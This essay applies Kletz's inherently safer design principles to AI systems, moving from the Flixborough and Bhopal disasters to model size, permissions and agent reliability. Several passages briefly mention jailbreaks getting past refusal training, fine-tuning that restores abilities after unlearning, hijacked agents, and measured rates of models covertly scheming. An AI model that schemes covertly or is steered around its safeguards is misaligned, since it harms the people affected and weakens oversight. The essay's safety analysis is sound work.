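# Kletz's inherently safer design principles applied to AI systems: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify

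## What the four principles mean in a chemical plant

In inherently safer design, engineers remove or reduce a hazard before they add equipment to control it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), set out this approach for chemical plants in the 1970s. Engineers now teach it as four principles: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, argued that these strategies could apply to a broad range of other technologies. Applied to artificial intelligence, they suggest using the smallest model that can do a job, preferring a narrow tool to a general-purpose one, granting fewer permissions, and choosing designs that people can understand. Whether this advice works for an AI system depends on why it works in a chemical plant, and the reasons are easiest to see in the accident that prompted Kletz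 to state them.

### Flixborough

Shortly before 5 p.m. on Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, from which nobody escaped. In *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the court of inquiry estimated the force at 15 to 45 tons of TNT. A preliminary survey found damage to 1,821 houses. The court noted that many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day.

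The works made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6. Its first plant made an intermediate from phenol. In 1972 Nypro completed a second plant, which made the same intermediate by passing air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol. The cyclohexane ran downhill through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before, at 155°C and more than nine times atmospheric pressure. Only 6% of it reacted in each pass through all six reactors, according to Edwards (2014) in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*. Distillation columns separated out the other 94%, and pumps returned it to the reactors. The operators kept conversion low because pushing the reaction further produces unwanted by-products.

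A low conversion means a large inventory, the engineers' word for the quantity of hazardous material present. At Flixborough, 6% of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass, so nearly 17 tonnes (1/0.06) had to go through the reactors for every tonne that reacted. If a plant must convert P tonnes an hour, a fraction x reacts on each pass, and the liquid spends t hours in the reactors, then the reactors hold Pt/x tonnes. Halving x doubles the amount of hot liquid in the reactors without increasing the plant's output. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz described the unreacted material as getting a series of "free rides" and called such processes inefficient as well as hazardous.

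The temperature made things worse. *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney, 2024) notes that the cyclohexane was about 75°C above its normal boiling point and stayed liquid only because it was under pressure. It turned to vapour as soon as it left the pipe. Estimates of how much escaped differ widely (Turney gives 10 to 15 tonnes, Edwards 40 tons), but it was enough to form a cloud that spread across the plant and reached a flame.

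The leak came from a repair. In March 1974 the staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. They took the reactor out and joined the fourth to the sixth with a bent 20-inch pipe between 28-inch openings. Their only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor, and they never tested the assembly up to the pressure at which the safety valves would open. It held for two months. The court concluded that the plant had been well designed and that this modification had destroyed its integrity. Engineers have since argued about why the pipe gave way when it did. Turney recounts a theory that water mixing with hot cyclohexane caused a sudden surge of pressure. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, still lists a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe as a possible cause, although the court had rejected it.

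Kletz's lesson from Flixborough holds whichever of these accounts is right. He pointed out that many oxidation plants contained large inventories of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. A better pipe would have made a release less likely, but keeping less liquid in the reactors would have made any release smaller, whatever broke. (Nypro also stored 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, far beyond what its licences covered, but the court found that this played no part in the disaster.) The court suggested something similar, that money spent on making the original plant safer might often do more good than elaborate safety systems.

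### "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak"

Kletz moved into safety from production. In *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, he recalled that ICI gave him the safety job in 1968, after its fatal accident rate had worsened over the previous ten years. Without that record, he wrote, such an unusual appointment would have made him wonder what he had done wrong. In 1977 he gave the Society of Chemical Industry's Jubilee Lecture in Widnes, titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Many later accounts date the lecture to 1978 because it was published that year.

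Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer who spent 35 years at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, summarized the lecture in the trade magazine CEP (2012). Kletz asked whether plants really needed large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether something less hazardous would do instead, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. He complained that nobody had been asking these questions. Designers had given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory, and in his words "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design". He thought some large inventories were essential and that good design and operation could keep them under control. He asked only that designers make a low inventory one of their aims, and he expected that in many cases they could achieve it.

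Kletz had already made the argument to his colleagues in ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.95*, in January 1977, crediting a company seminar held the previous October. He wrote that engineers usually design a plant, try to think of all the hazards, then find ways to control them, usually by adding equipment. For a plant full of flammable gas, they add gas detectors, emergency valves, water sprays, insulation and fire-fighting gear. A process that needs less gas needs less of this equipment, as well as smaller vessels, pipes and foundations. His household example was the stairs, which he called the most dangerous thing in a house. Handrails and a secure carpet make stairs safer, but living in a bungalow avoids the hazard altogether.

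Designers add on safety equipment partly because they find hazards late. In ICI's *Is There a Simpler Solution?* (November 1978), Kletz observed that companies looked for hazards through operability studies, systematic reviews of what could go wrong in a design, and that by then it was often too late to change the process. The vessels were already on order, so if a study showed that a stronger vessel would have made a relief valve unnecessary, the plant got the relief valve. Kletz also described a case where the designers did change the design. They had specified a titanium blower for chlorine gas. Because titanium reacts rapidly with dry chlorine, they had added an elaborate control system to keep the gas wet. They eventually chose an old-fashioned blower of rubber-covered steel, which was less reliable mechanically but did not react with dry chlorine, so much of the control system became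 unnecessary.

Parts of the idea are much older than Kletz. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces it to people who built riverside villages on high ground instead of relying on dikes. The industry was slow to adopt the idea after Kletz stated it, though progress quickened after the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India. Kletz blamed the slow adoption on organization as much as technology. A compact rotating machine called Higee, for example, could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, yet very few were in use, even in the company that invented it. Distillation was a small part of the cost of any one project, so no project manager wanted to risk a delay for a small saving.

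### Hazard, risk and the four kinds of control

Kletz's argument rests on the difference between hazard and risk, which everyday speech blurs. A hazard is a property of a material, system or operating condition that can cause harm. Chlorine is toxic to breathe, petrol burns, and a cylinder of compressed air holds a great deal of energy, whether or not an accident happens. Risk also takes into account the chance that the harm will happen. Citterio (2016), in *Introduction to Green and Sustainable Chemistry*, gives the usual formula for risk as likelihood multiplied by magnitude.

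The distinction matters because the formula can give the same answer for two very different plants. Suppose a tank has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 20 people, so the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. One plant could cut this to 0.002 by installing an automatic shut-off valve that works nine times out of ten. Another could do the same by reducing its stock until a complete release would kill at most two people. If the tank leaks and the valve fails, 20 people die at the first plant, whereas a leak at the second kills no more than two.

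A safeguard, such as a shut-off valve, an alarm, a filter or a procedure, is added to control a hazard that is still present. The worst-case ceiling is the greatest harm still possible when every safeguard has failed. Safeguards make an accident less likely to reach that ceiling, but they don't lower it. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, states that all safety controls can reduce the probability of the worst case, but inherently safer design can also put an absolute upper limit on how bad a release could be.

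Safeguards do fail, sometimes because of what looks like good practice. Kletz told his ICI readers about a plant that mixed oxygen with a hydrocarbon. An automatic trip shut off the oxygen if its level rose too high, and the staff tested the trip every day. The test took more than an hour, so the trip was out of action for about a twentieth of the time. One day the oxygen level rose during the test, and the resulting explosion injured ten people and did about £2 million of damage.

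Engineers group hazard controls into four kinds, which Hendershot illustrates with a lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed. Inherent control eliminates the hazard or reduces it until its consequences are tolerable, for example by using a string trimmer, which has no blade. Sheep or goats would also replace the blade, but he notes that they bring other safety problems. Passive control leaves the blade in place and relies on something that works simply by being there, such as the metal deck that keeps hands and feet away. Active control detects a condition and responds to it, as a "dead man" switch does when it disengages the blade after the operator lets go of the handle. Procedural control depends on people, who can learn to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

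That is also the usual order of effectiveness, because the measures differ in how much has to go right each time. A string trimmer has no blade that could cut off a toe. A mower's deck protects the user only if it is intact. The switch must be intact, sense that the handle has been released, and move the parts that stop the blade. The shoes work only if somebody puts them on every time. Kletz likewise distinguished inherent measures from passive ones, which people often confuse. Fire insulation is passive because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids both problems. Added devices can also create new hazards. Early car air bags, an active safeguard, seriously injured and sometimes killed small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly.

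Hendershot qualifies this ranking with "usually (but not always)", and nobody in the field proposes to do without the other three kinds of control. Real plants have many hazards, and some cannot be eliminated. The boundaries between the kinds of control are also unclear. If a runaway reaction can reach a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch and the vessel can withstand 200, some engineers call the vessel inherently safer, and others call it passive because the pressure can still arise. Hendershot wrote in CEP that the label is unimportant so long as the design is sound. That is surely right for somebody building a reactor, but the label matters more to anybody judging a claim that a design is inherently safer, because such a claim means that the hazard itself has been reduced.

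### The principles and their names

Inherent control is where the four principles belong. Hendershot and Kletz supply an illustration of each.

| Principle | Kletz's name for it | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Intensification | Have less hazardous material or energy in the plant at any one time. | Make phosgene, a toxic gas, on demand instead of storing tons of it. |
| Substitute | Substitution | Replace a hazardous material or reaction with a less hazardous one. | Disinfect a swimming pool with a solid chlorine compound instead of cylinders of chlorine gas. |
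| Moderate | Attenuation | Use the hazardous material in a milder form or under milder conditions. | Use ammonia dissolved in water instead of pure ammonia. |
| Simplify | Simplification, or elimination of unnecessary equipment and operations | Remove complexity that gives people and parts more chances to go wrong. | Put two valves that need operating together on the same floor instead of different ones. |

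Kletz called minimizing "intensification" because making the same amount of product in a smaller vessel requires a more intense reaction, through better mixing for example. Hendershot describes a chlorination process in which a new reactor, a third the size of the old one, cut the time for each batch by 75% and chlorine consumption by half. Kletz's ideal was to use so little of the hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it leaks out. He preferred intensification to substitution where a designer could have either, because a smaller plant is also cheaper.

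Moderating can reduce the harm a chemical can do without reducing its quantity. Edwards explains that pure ammonia at 21°C has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so it must be kept in a pressure vessel and vaporizes quickly if the vessel breaks. In a 19% solution in water, the ammonia's vapour pressure is well below one atmosphere, so a spill does not boil or form a large cloud. Hendershot cites a plant where changing to a 28% solution shortened the distance a dangerous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten.

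Simplifying differs in kind from the other three principles because it reduces risk more than hazard. Hendershot defines it as removing needless complexity to reduce the likelihood of human error. Moving a valve, for example, makes a mistake less likely, but it does not make the fluid in the pipe less toxic or reduce the amount of it. Kletz seems to have been aware of the difference. In a passage that the National Research Council quotes from his later book with Paul Amyotte, the measures that produce inherently safer design are intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects, but not simplification. The fourfold scheme that engineers teach today comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, which added simplification.

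Limitation of effects, which was a separate principle before the fourfold scheme, means designing a plant so that a failure does less damage. Kletz wrote that the limit should come from changing the reaction conditions or restricting the energy available, not from adding something on. The Center's scheme divides the idea among its own headings and counts building a plant far from houses as moderating. Kletz and Amyotte accepted such differences, remarking that one person's "intensify" may be another's "minimize".

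Simplicity was one of several features Kletz wanted in what he called a "friendly" plant, a phrase he adapted from "user-friendly" computers. He reasoned that designers can recheck their work, while operators get no second chance and cannot work without error all day, every day. A friendly plant therefore tolerates mistakes and faults. For example, every pipe can withstand the highest pressure that a wrongly closed valve could produce. One failure does not set off others, and parts cannot be fitted the wrong way round. The plant is easy to control, and its software and management procedures are designed with the same care. Operators can also see its status clearly. Kletz recommended translucent plastic tanks for liquids that do not burn, so that the operator can see the level without relying on a gauge that may be faulty.

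### Why "safer" and never "safe"

In 1977 Kletz spoke of "intrinsically safer" plants. He soon changed the word to "inherently", because "intrinsically safe" already had a fixed meaning for electrical equipment for use near flammable gases. He kept the comparative "safer" because, as he and Amyotte wrote in their book, "we cannot remove all hazards". The Flixborough court had given a practical reason for the same caution. No plant can be absolutely safe, any more than a car or a home can, and people who believe that theirs is safe because it complies with the rules become less alert.

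A design is inherently safer than a stated alternative when a permanent change, inseparable from the design, makes its hazard smaller. The requirement that the change be permanent and inseparable comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. It excludes safety glasses and a mower's safety switch, because an operator can take off the glasses and a mechanic can disconnect the switch. A string trimmer meets the requirement because adding a blade would turn it into a different machine.

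"Inherently safer" is a comparative term, so anyone who uses it needs to name the alternative. In 2010 the Center drew up a definition for the US Department of Homeland Security, and the National Research Council committee reprinted a summary of it. Under that definition, a technology can be called inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology, and anyone making the comparison has to specify which hazards it covers, where they are, and which people they might affect.

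Naming the hazard matters because a change that reduces one hazard can increase another. Hendershot gives the example of water-based latex paint, which is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and solvent toxicity. But because it is less toxic, microorganisms can grow in it, so the manufacturer has to add a biocide and rely on a procedure to make sure that happens. Replacing a flammable solvent with carbon dioxide under high pressure removes a fire hazard but introduces a pressure hazard. Edwards points out that bleach may be safer to transport than liquefied chlorine but may also take more truckloads, in which case the comparison has to include the whole supply chain.

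Sometimes the hazard is the property that people pay for. Petrol has to burn to be useful in a car, so no refinery process can design out its flammability. For such cases, Hendershot advises in CEP looking at how much of the product the plant holds at once and whether the equipment and procedures can be made inherently safer. Any hazard that remains needs safeguards.

### Terms for AI systems

Asking the same questions about software requires only a few AI terms. A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question or an image, and computes an output, such as a passage of text. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine the output for each input. A large language model, which processes and produces text, has billions of parameters or more.

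Training sets a model's parameters. Software runs the model on a great many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the average error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples, to suit it to a particular task or style of response.

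A model by itself only computes outputs. A general agent, or agent for short, is an AI system built on a general-purpose model that plans and takes actions over many steps. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and connects it to the outside world through tool calls. A tool call is an output in an agreed format that the software treats as a request, such as to search a database, run code or send an email. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

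An affordance is any action that a system's surroundings make possible for it. A permission is an affordance that somebody has deliberately granted and can withhold. For example, a company might give an agent that sorts invoices permission to read the accounts folder but not to make payments. If the model produces a tool call for a payment, the software does not carry it out.

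## What counts as a hazard in an AI system, and how to test a mapping

Anyone who calls an AI system inherently safer has to say which hazard it has less of. At Flixborough, the hazard was clearly the tonnes of cyclohexane held far above its boiling point. An AI system has no obvious equivalent, and people have meant quite different things by "inherent" when applying it to AI.

### What "inherent" has meant so far

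Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for machine learning counterparts to four broad safety strategies from the engineering literature: inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as making a beam stronger than its load requires), designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. Kletz's four principles would all belong under inherently safe design. Varshney explained that strategy with an airship. Removing the hydrogen eliminates the hazard, while a device that stops the hydrogen igniting only controls it.

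Varshney identified the hazard in a model as a misleading pattern in its training data. Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays, and most of the sick patients in its examples came from a hospital whose machine prints a mark in the corner of the image. The model may rely on the mark and then fail at a hospital whose machine doesn't print one. Varshney proposed using models that people can interpret, so that they can find and remove such patterns, and leaving out inputs that have no causal relation to the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

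A model that never receives the corner of the image cannot rely on the mark, so this remedy has some of the permanence that process engineers ask for. But it makes a wrong diagnosis less likely without making it less harmful to the patient. Simplifying a plant similarly reduces risk more than hazard.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted Varshney's scheme for self-driving cars but set aside its first category, inherently safe AI, which "we believe we are far from reaching". Their reasons were practical. A model learns from examples, so engineers have no full specification to check it against. It has too many parameters for anyone to review, and proving that a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern AI) behaves correctly quickly becomes unmanageable as the network grows. They focused instead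 on detecting errors while the car is running and making models cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They disagree with Varshney less than it seems, because they were asking whether AI could be inherently *safe*, which Kletz would not have claimed for any plant.

Other authors disagree about where the best controls belong. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, put changes to the training data first, as the closest thing to inherently safe design, followed by changes to the model, the system around it, and finally the wider world. Engineers who specialize in dependable computer systems instead trust the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered. There is a good argument for this too, since engineers can analyse a simple mechanical or software limit far more thoroughly than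 a large neural network. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) lists many controls for models that write code but does not rank them, because priorities depend on the particular system and its costs.

Neither approach matches Kletz's distinction between inherent and added safety, because both classify measures by whether they are inside or outside the model. A robot arm with a motor too weak to break a bone is inherently safer than one with a strong motor, even if the same model controls both. A filter that screens the model's outputs is also outside the model, but it is an added safeguard.

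Two publications from 2026 criticize AI developers for neglecting inherent safety. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that it is better to design points of hazard out of a system than to control them, and that current AI research pays too little attention to doing so. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, finds in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026) that AI safety has many protection layers "but very few equivalents of inherent safety".

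Kroll and colleagues use "hazard" more broadly than Kletz did, to mean a state of the whole system, including its people and organizations, that can lead to harm. One of their examples is a program that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The program used past spending as a proxy for medical need. Because less was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, it underestimated how ill they were. This could happen without any component breaking. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise treats safety as a property of the technology together with its users and institutions. A designer who looks for hazards only in the model will miss such cases.

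Nobody appears to have published a mapping of all four of Kletz's principles, by name, to AI. Koelemij comes closest. He says process engineers prefer to eliminate hazards, reduce them and limit hazardous inventories, but he doesn't work out what each would mean for a model. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) borrows other engineering ideas, such as safety margins and firebreaks.

### Four candidates for the hazard

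Suppose a company lets the agent that sorts its invoices make payments as well. The hazard could lie in what the model can do, such as filling in a payment form or writing a persuasive email, or in what it tends to do, including how often it pays a forged invoice. It could also lie in what the agent can reach, which now includes a bank account, or in how many copies are running, since a company can start 200 copies of an agent far more easily than it can hire 200 clerks.

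*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes capability control, which limits what a model can do, from alignment, which means getting it to behave as people intend. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli distinguish "upstream" hazards, which belong to a model whatever its use, from "downstream" hazards, which arise where people use it.

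A little notation shows why the separation matters. Let A be the set of harmful actions that the model is able to carry out and that its surroundings make possible. Let h(a) be the harm done by action a, and p(a) the probability that the agent takes it. If it takes at most one such action, then

expected harm = Σ p(a)h(a), summed over every a in A

worst-case ceiling = the largest h(a) in A

The model's tendencies affect p(a), so they change the expected harm. They don't change the ceiling unless some probability falls to exactly zero, which no test can establish. Removing an ability or an affordance takes actions out of A, which can lower the ceiling. Harms can also add up across copies. If each of 200 copies can pay out at most £5,000 a day, the company can lose up to £1 million a day. The copies share the same weaknesses, so if one accepts a forged invoice, the others probably will too.

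On this account, a model's tendency is more like the failure rate of a valve than the chlorine behind it. A strong inclination to deceive people does fit the definition of a hazard as a property that can cause harm, but how much harm it can cause depends on what the model can do and reach.

Koelemij goes further and argues that risk comes from an AI system's authority, not its capability. In his view, a system that understands a reactor is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can operate it may be. This argument works well for a control room but less well for a public chatbot that knows how to attack a computer network, because the user can supply whatever access the chatbot lacks. Koelemij also accepts that advice can influence what operators do. Both capability and reach therefore have to stay on the list of hazards.

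### Why there are no tonnes of AI

Kletz could ask for a smaller inventory of a hazardous chemical such as cyclohexane because a designer can calculate the quantity from a drawing, and the result doesn't depend on who measures it. Physics also relates the quantity to the harm. For example, the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the mass of explosive, so cutting the mass to one eighth roughly halves the distance.

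Even in process engineering, the National Research Council found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. Many of the proposed indexes combine fire, toxicity, pressure and other hazards into a single score, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Dow Chemical's Fire and Explosion Index avoids part of the problem by leaving toxicity to a separate index. Engineers can compare two plants on one hazard much more easily than on all hazards together.

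Measuring even one hazard in a model is difficult. A model that scores 80% on a test of hacking skill is not necessarily twice as hazardous as one that scores 40%. Scores also depend on how testers phrase their requests and which tools they connect. If a model fails a test, the testers know only that their method did not bring out the ability, and someone else may find a method that does. Test results therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do, but a safety claim requires an upper bound.

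Tendencies are easier to count but hard to rule out. If an agent handles 1,000 test invoices without paying a forged one, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule. At that rate, two hundred copies that each handle 100 invoices a day could still make 60 such errors daily. This estimate also assumes that real invoices resemble the test ones and that the agent stays the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that change through experience as a moving target for risk assessment, and lists identifying the sources of risk in agents as an open problem.

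Reach and the number of copies are easier to measure. A company can list what its agent has access to, but the length of the list means little, since permission to make payments may matter more than permission to read a hundred folders. Some kinds of access have natural units, such as pounds spent per day or the number of customer records. An operator can count the copies of a model that it runs itself, but if the model's parameters are free to download, nobody can know the total.

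### Five questions

The definitions that process engineers use suggest five questions to ask of any proposed mapping.

1. **Which hazard does the claim concern, and can anyone measure it?** As the Homeland Security definition requires, the claim must name both the hazard and the alternative.
2. **Does the hazard shrink, or does the change add a barrier?** This is what separates inherent control from the passive, active and procedural kinds.
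3. **Is the worst-case ceiling lower with every safeguard off?** This comes from the National Research Council's point about an absolute upper limit on a release. It is also a check on the previous answer, since people can describe almost any barrier as a reduction.
4. **Can somebody undo the change without rebuilding the system?** The Center for Chemical Process Safety wants the reduction to be permanent and inseparable from the design.
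5. **Does the hazard move elsewhere?** A plant that installs a smaller storage tank may have to switch from rail cars to trucks. A rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a truck, so the plant's neighbours may be safer while people along the road are worse off.

These questions test only whether "inherently safer" is the right description of a change. A change that does badly on them can still be worth making, because good safeguards save lives. A verbal mapping keeps only the principle's name, because the reason the principle works in a plant does not apply to AI at all.

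### Two easy cases

Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, or by having people compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses the second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, under the heading of eliminating hazards, though it acknowledges that harmful outputs remain possible. It classes guardrails, such as output filters, as risk reduction.

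Refusal training leaves the hazard in place, although there is some case for calling refusal inherent, because it resides in the model's parameters and a user cannot disconnect it as a mechanic can disconnect a mower's safety switch. Suppose the hazard is the model's ability to help somebody break into computer networks. Refusal training makes the model less likely to use this ability on request, but a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal, known as a jailbreak, can get the same help as before. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers have since made some models much harder to jailbreak, which lowers the probability of harm but not the maximum harm possible.

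Undoing refusal training also doesn't require a new model. Ziosi and colleagues report that users can restore dangerous abilities through prompts or fine-tuning even after "unlearning", a kind of training intended to remove those abilities. Refusals may also move the hazard elsewhere, because a user who is refused may try a less careful company's model. Refusal training is therefore a safeguard, and it can be a very good one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a related kind of training cut scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%.

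Now suppose that the company never gives its invoice agent the password to the bank account, while an otherwise identical agent has the password and an instruction not to use it. The hazard is an unauthorized payment, which the company can measure in pounds. Withholding the password denies the agent access to the account, rather than adding a barrier to access it already has. The agent without the password still cannot log in if the instructions, filters and monitoring all fail, whereas the other agent can then empty the account.

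This conclusion depends on the agent being unable to get the password. An employee may have left it in an email that the agent can read, or the agent may persuade somebody to reveal it. The agent might also cause the same loss without the password, by altering an invoice so that a clerk pays the wrong person.

Withholding the password does less well on permanence, because an administrator can issue it in a minute. It resembles keeping a large tank nearly empty, when a smaller tank would make overfilling impossible. A payment system that software cannot log in to would be closer to the smaller tank. Still, it matters who can undo a change, because any user who finds the right words may get around a refusal, but only somebody with authority over the account can issue the password.

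Some of the hazard also moves to the clerk who now makes the payments, since clerks can be fooled too, especially if the agent sends them 300 invoices a day to approve. The company gives up some convenience as well. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 people who develop AI agents, 8 of whom had limited which tools their agents could access or how the agents could use them. It found that such controls narrowed what agents could do or made them less flexible.

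### The gasoline objection

More generally, the hazardous property may be the one people want. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit, and removing that skill would make the product worthless.

Gasoline poses the same problem in a refinery. Hendershot proposed accepting the flammable product and reducing the hazard in the plant around it by holding less at a time and choosing inherently safer equipment and procedures.

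The same answer partly works for the flaw-finding model. Its owner can run fewer copies, or give the model a copy of the software to examine instead of access to the machines that customers depend on. Neither measure makes the model worse at finding flaws, though fewer copies will find them more slowly. The answer is weaker when the information itself is harmful, because a description of a serious flaw is dangerous as soon as it reaches someone who would exploit it.

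Gasoline is also a harder case than many AI systems. Its usefulness and its danger come from the same property, whereas a general-purpose model has many abilities and any one job uses only some of them. For example, an agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to know how to break into a bank.

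## Minimize: using the smallest model that can do the task

Minimizing works in a chemical plant because a leak cannot release more material than the plant contains. The nearest equivalent for AI is to use the smallest model that can do the job, since a smaller model should be less able to cause harms that take skill. But a smaller model also tends to make more mistakes, whereas a smaller tank does not leak more often.

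### Bhopal and phosgene

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and extremely toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and most of the contents escaped as gas over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby, killing thousands of people. The company had shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the tank cool, the flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralizing it could not handle so much.

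MIC was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used in a later one to produce an insecticide. Storing MIC let either step continue while the other was under repair. Kletz commented that this was convenient but not essential. After the accident, the American company DuPont, which also made pesticides from MIC, built a process that consumed MIC as fast as it produced it.

Phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, is another intermediate. Manufacturers make it by passing carbon monoxide and chlorine over a carbon catalyst, and use it to produce plastics and pesticides. A plant can store tonnes of phosgene in a tank, or it can run a small generator that makes phosgene only as fast as the next step needs it. With a generator, a leak releases at most M + rT, where M is the amount in the equipment, r is the rate of production and T is the time until production stops.

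Suppose the equipment holds 50 kg of phosgene and the generator makes 600 kg an hour. If the operators stop the generator within five minutes, a broken pipe releases 100 kg, compared with 20,000 kg from a ruptured 20-tonne tank. If nobody stops it, gas keeps escaping until the chlorine runs out, but only at 10 kg a minute. The plant must still hold some chlorine, which is also toxic, though less toxic than phosgene.

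### The case for a smaller model

The smallest sufficient model is the least capable model that completes a task at the required reliability. The argument for using it is that many tasks need little ability, and a smaller model can do less by mistake or for someone who misuses it.

The premise about mistakes and misuse holds for harms that take skill, such as writing working attack code for a thief. But many harms take no skill. Deleting a customer's records may take one short command, and a model that has misread the request can issue that command as easily as one that has understood it. Using a smaller model removes the actions that need ability from A, the set of harmful actions open to an agent. It leaves the actions that need only access, and may make them more likely.

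The evidence that many tasks need little ability comes largely from people who want to save money. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, counts a language model as small if it can run on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities, because its software gives the model carefully worded instructions and expects an answer in one fixed format. It says a small model can learn to give such answers through fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

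"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates what share of three open-source agents' calls to large models could be handled by specialized small models. The estimate is 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with separate agents as product manager, engineer and tester; 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and clicking. The small models would write routine code, fill in templates and repeat familiar sequences of clicks. Large models would still handle software design, debugging and unexpected errors.

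Belcak and colleagues based these figures on their judgement of what each agent does, without replacing the models and counting the failures. When they call small models "inherently" more suitable, they mean easier to adapt and operate. Their main argument is cost, since a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also recommends using small models by default and a large one for difficult calls. That saves money, but it does much less to limit the worst-case harm. If MetaGPT sent 60% of its calls to small models, the large model would still handle the other 40%, and somebody who took over the agent could direct requests to it. A chemical plant has the same problem if it draws less from a large tank each day but keeps the tank full. To reduce the worst-case harm, the designer has to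 remove the large model or restrict what it can reach.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A model can do well on single questions and still be inadequate for an agent, because an agent's task may take dozens of steps and one wrong step can make the whole task fail. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) calculates this effect from the per-step reliability ρ, the probability that the model carries out one step correctly. If the steps succeed or fail independently and all of them have to be right, a task of L steps succeeds with probability S = ρ^L. A model with a per-step reliability of 95% therefore completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and a model with 99% completes it 82% of the time.

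If the agent starts again after every failure, it needs 1/S attempts on average for each success, which is 2.8 for the 95% model and 1.2 for the 99% model. The average number of failed runs per success is 1/S − 1, so in completing 1,000 tasks the 95% model fails about 1,790 times and the 99% model about 220 times. The difference of four percentage points per step therefore leads to about eight times as many failures.

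Failed runs may waste only time and electricity if a program can check the results and discard bad ones, as when an agent copies figures out of a document. But if a failed run has already paid a supplier or deleted a file, discarding its result doesn't undo the harm. If failed runs do an average harm of c, the harm per completed task is c(1 − S)/S. In this example, the less reliable model does less harm overall only if its average failure is less than an eighth as harmful as the other model's. There is no general reason to expect that, since a mistaken payment of £5,000 does the same harm whichever model makes it.

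If a task allows only one attempt and must succeed 90% of the time, a model that is 95% reliable per step can handle at most 2 steps, and one that is 99% reliable can handle at most 10. A 20-step task would require about 99.5% reliability per step. For tasks beyond these limits, Siraj and Barbati advise changing the task, for example by asking a person to confirm each irreversible action.

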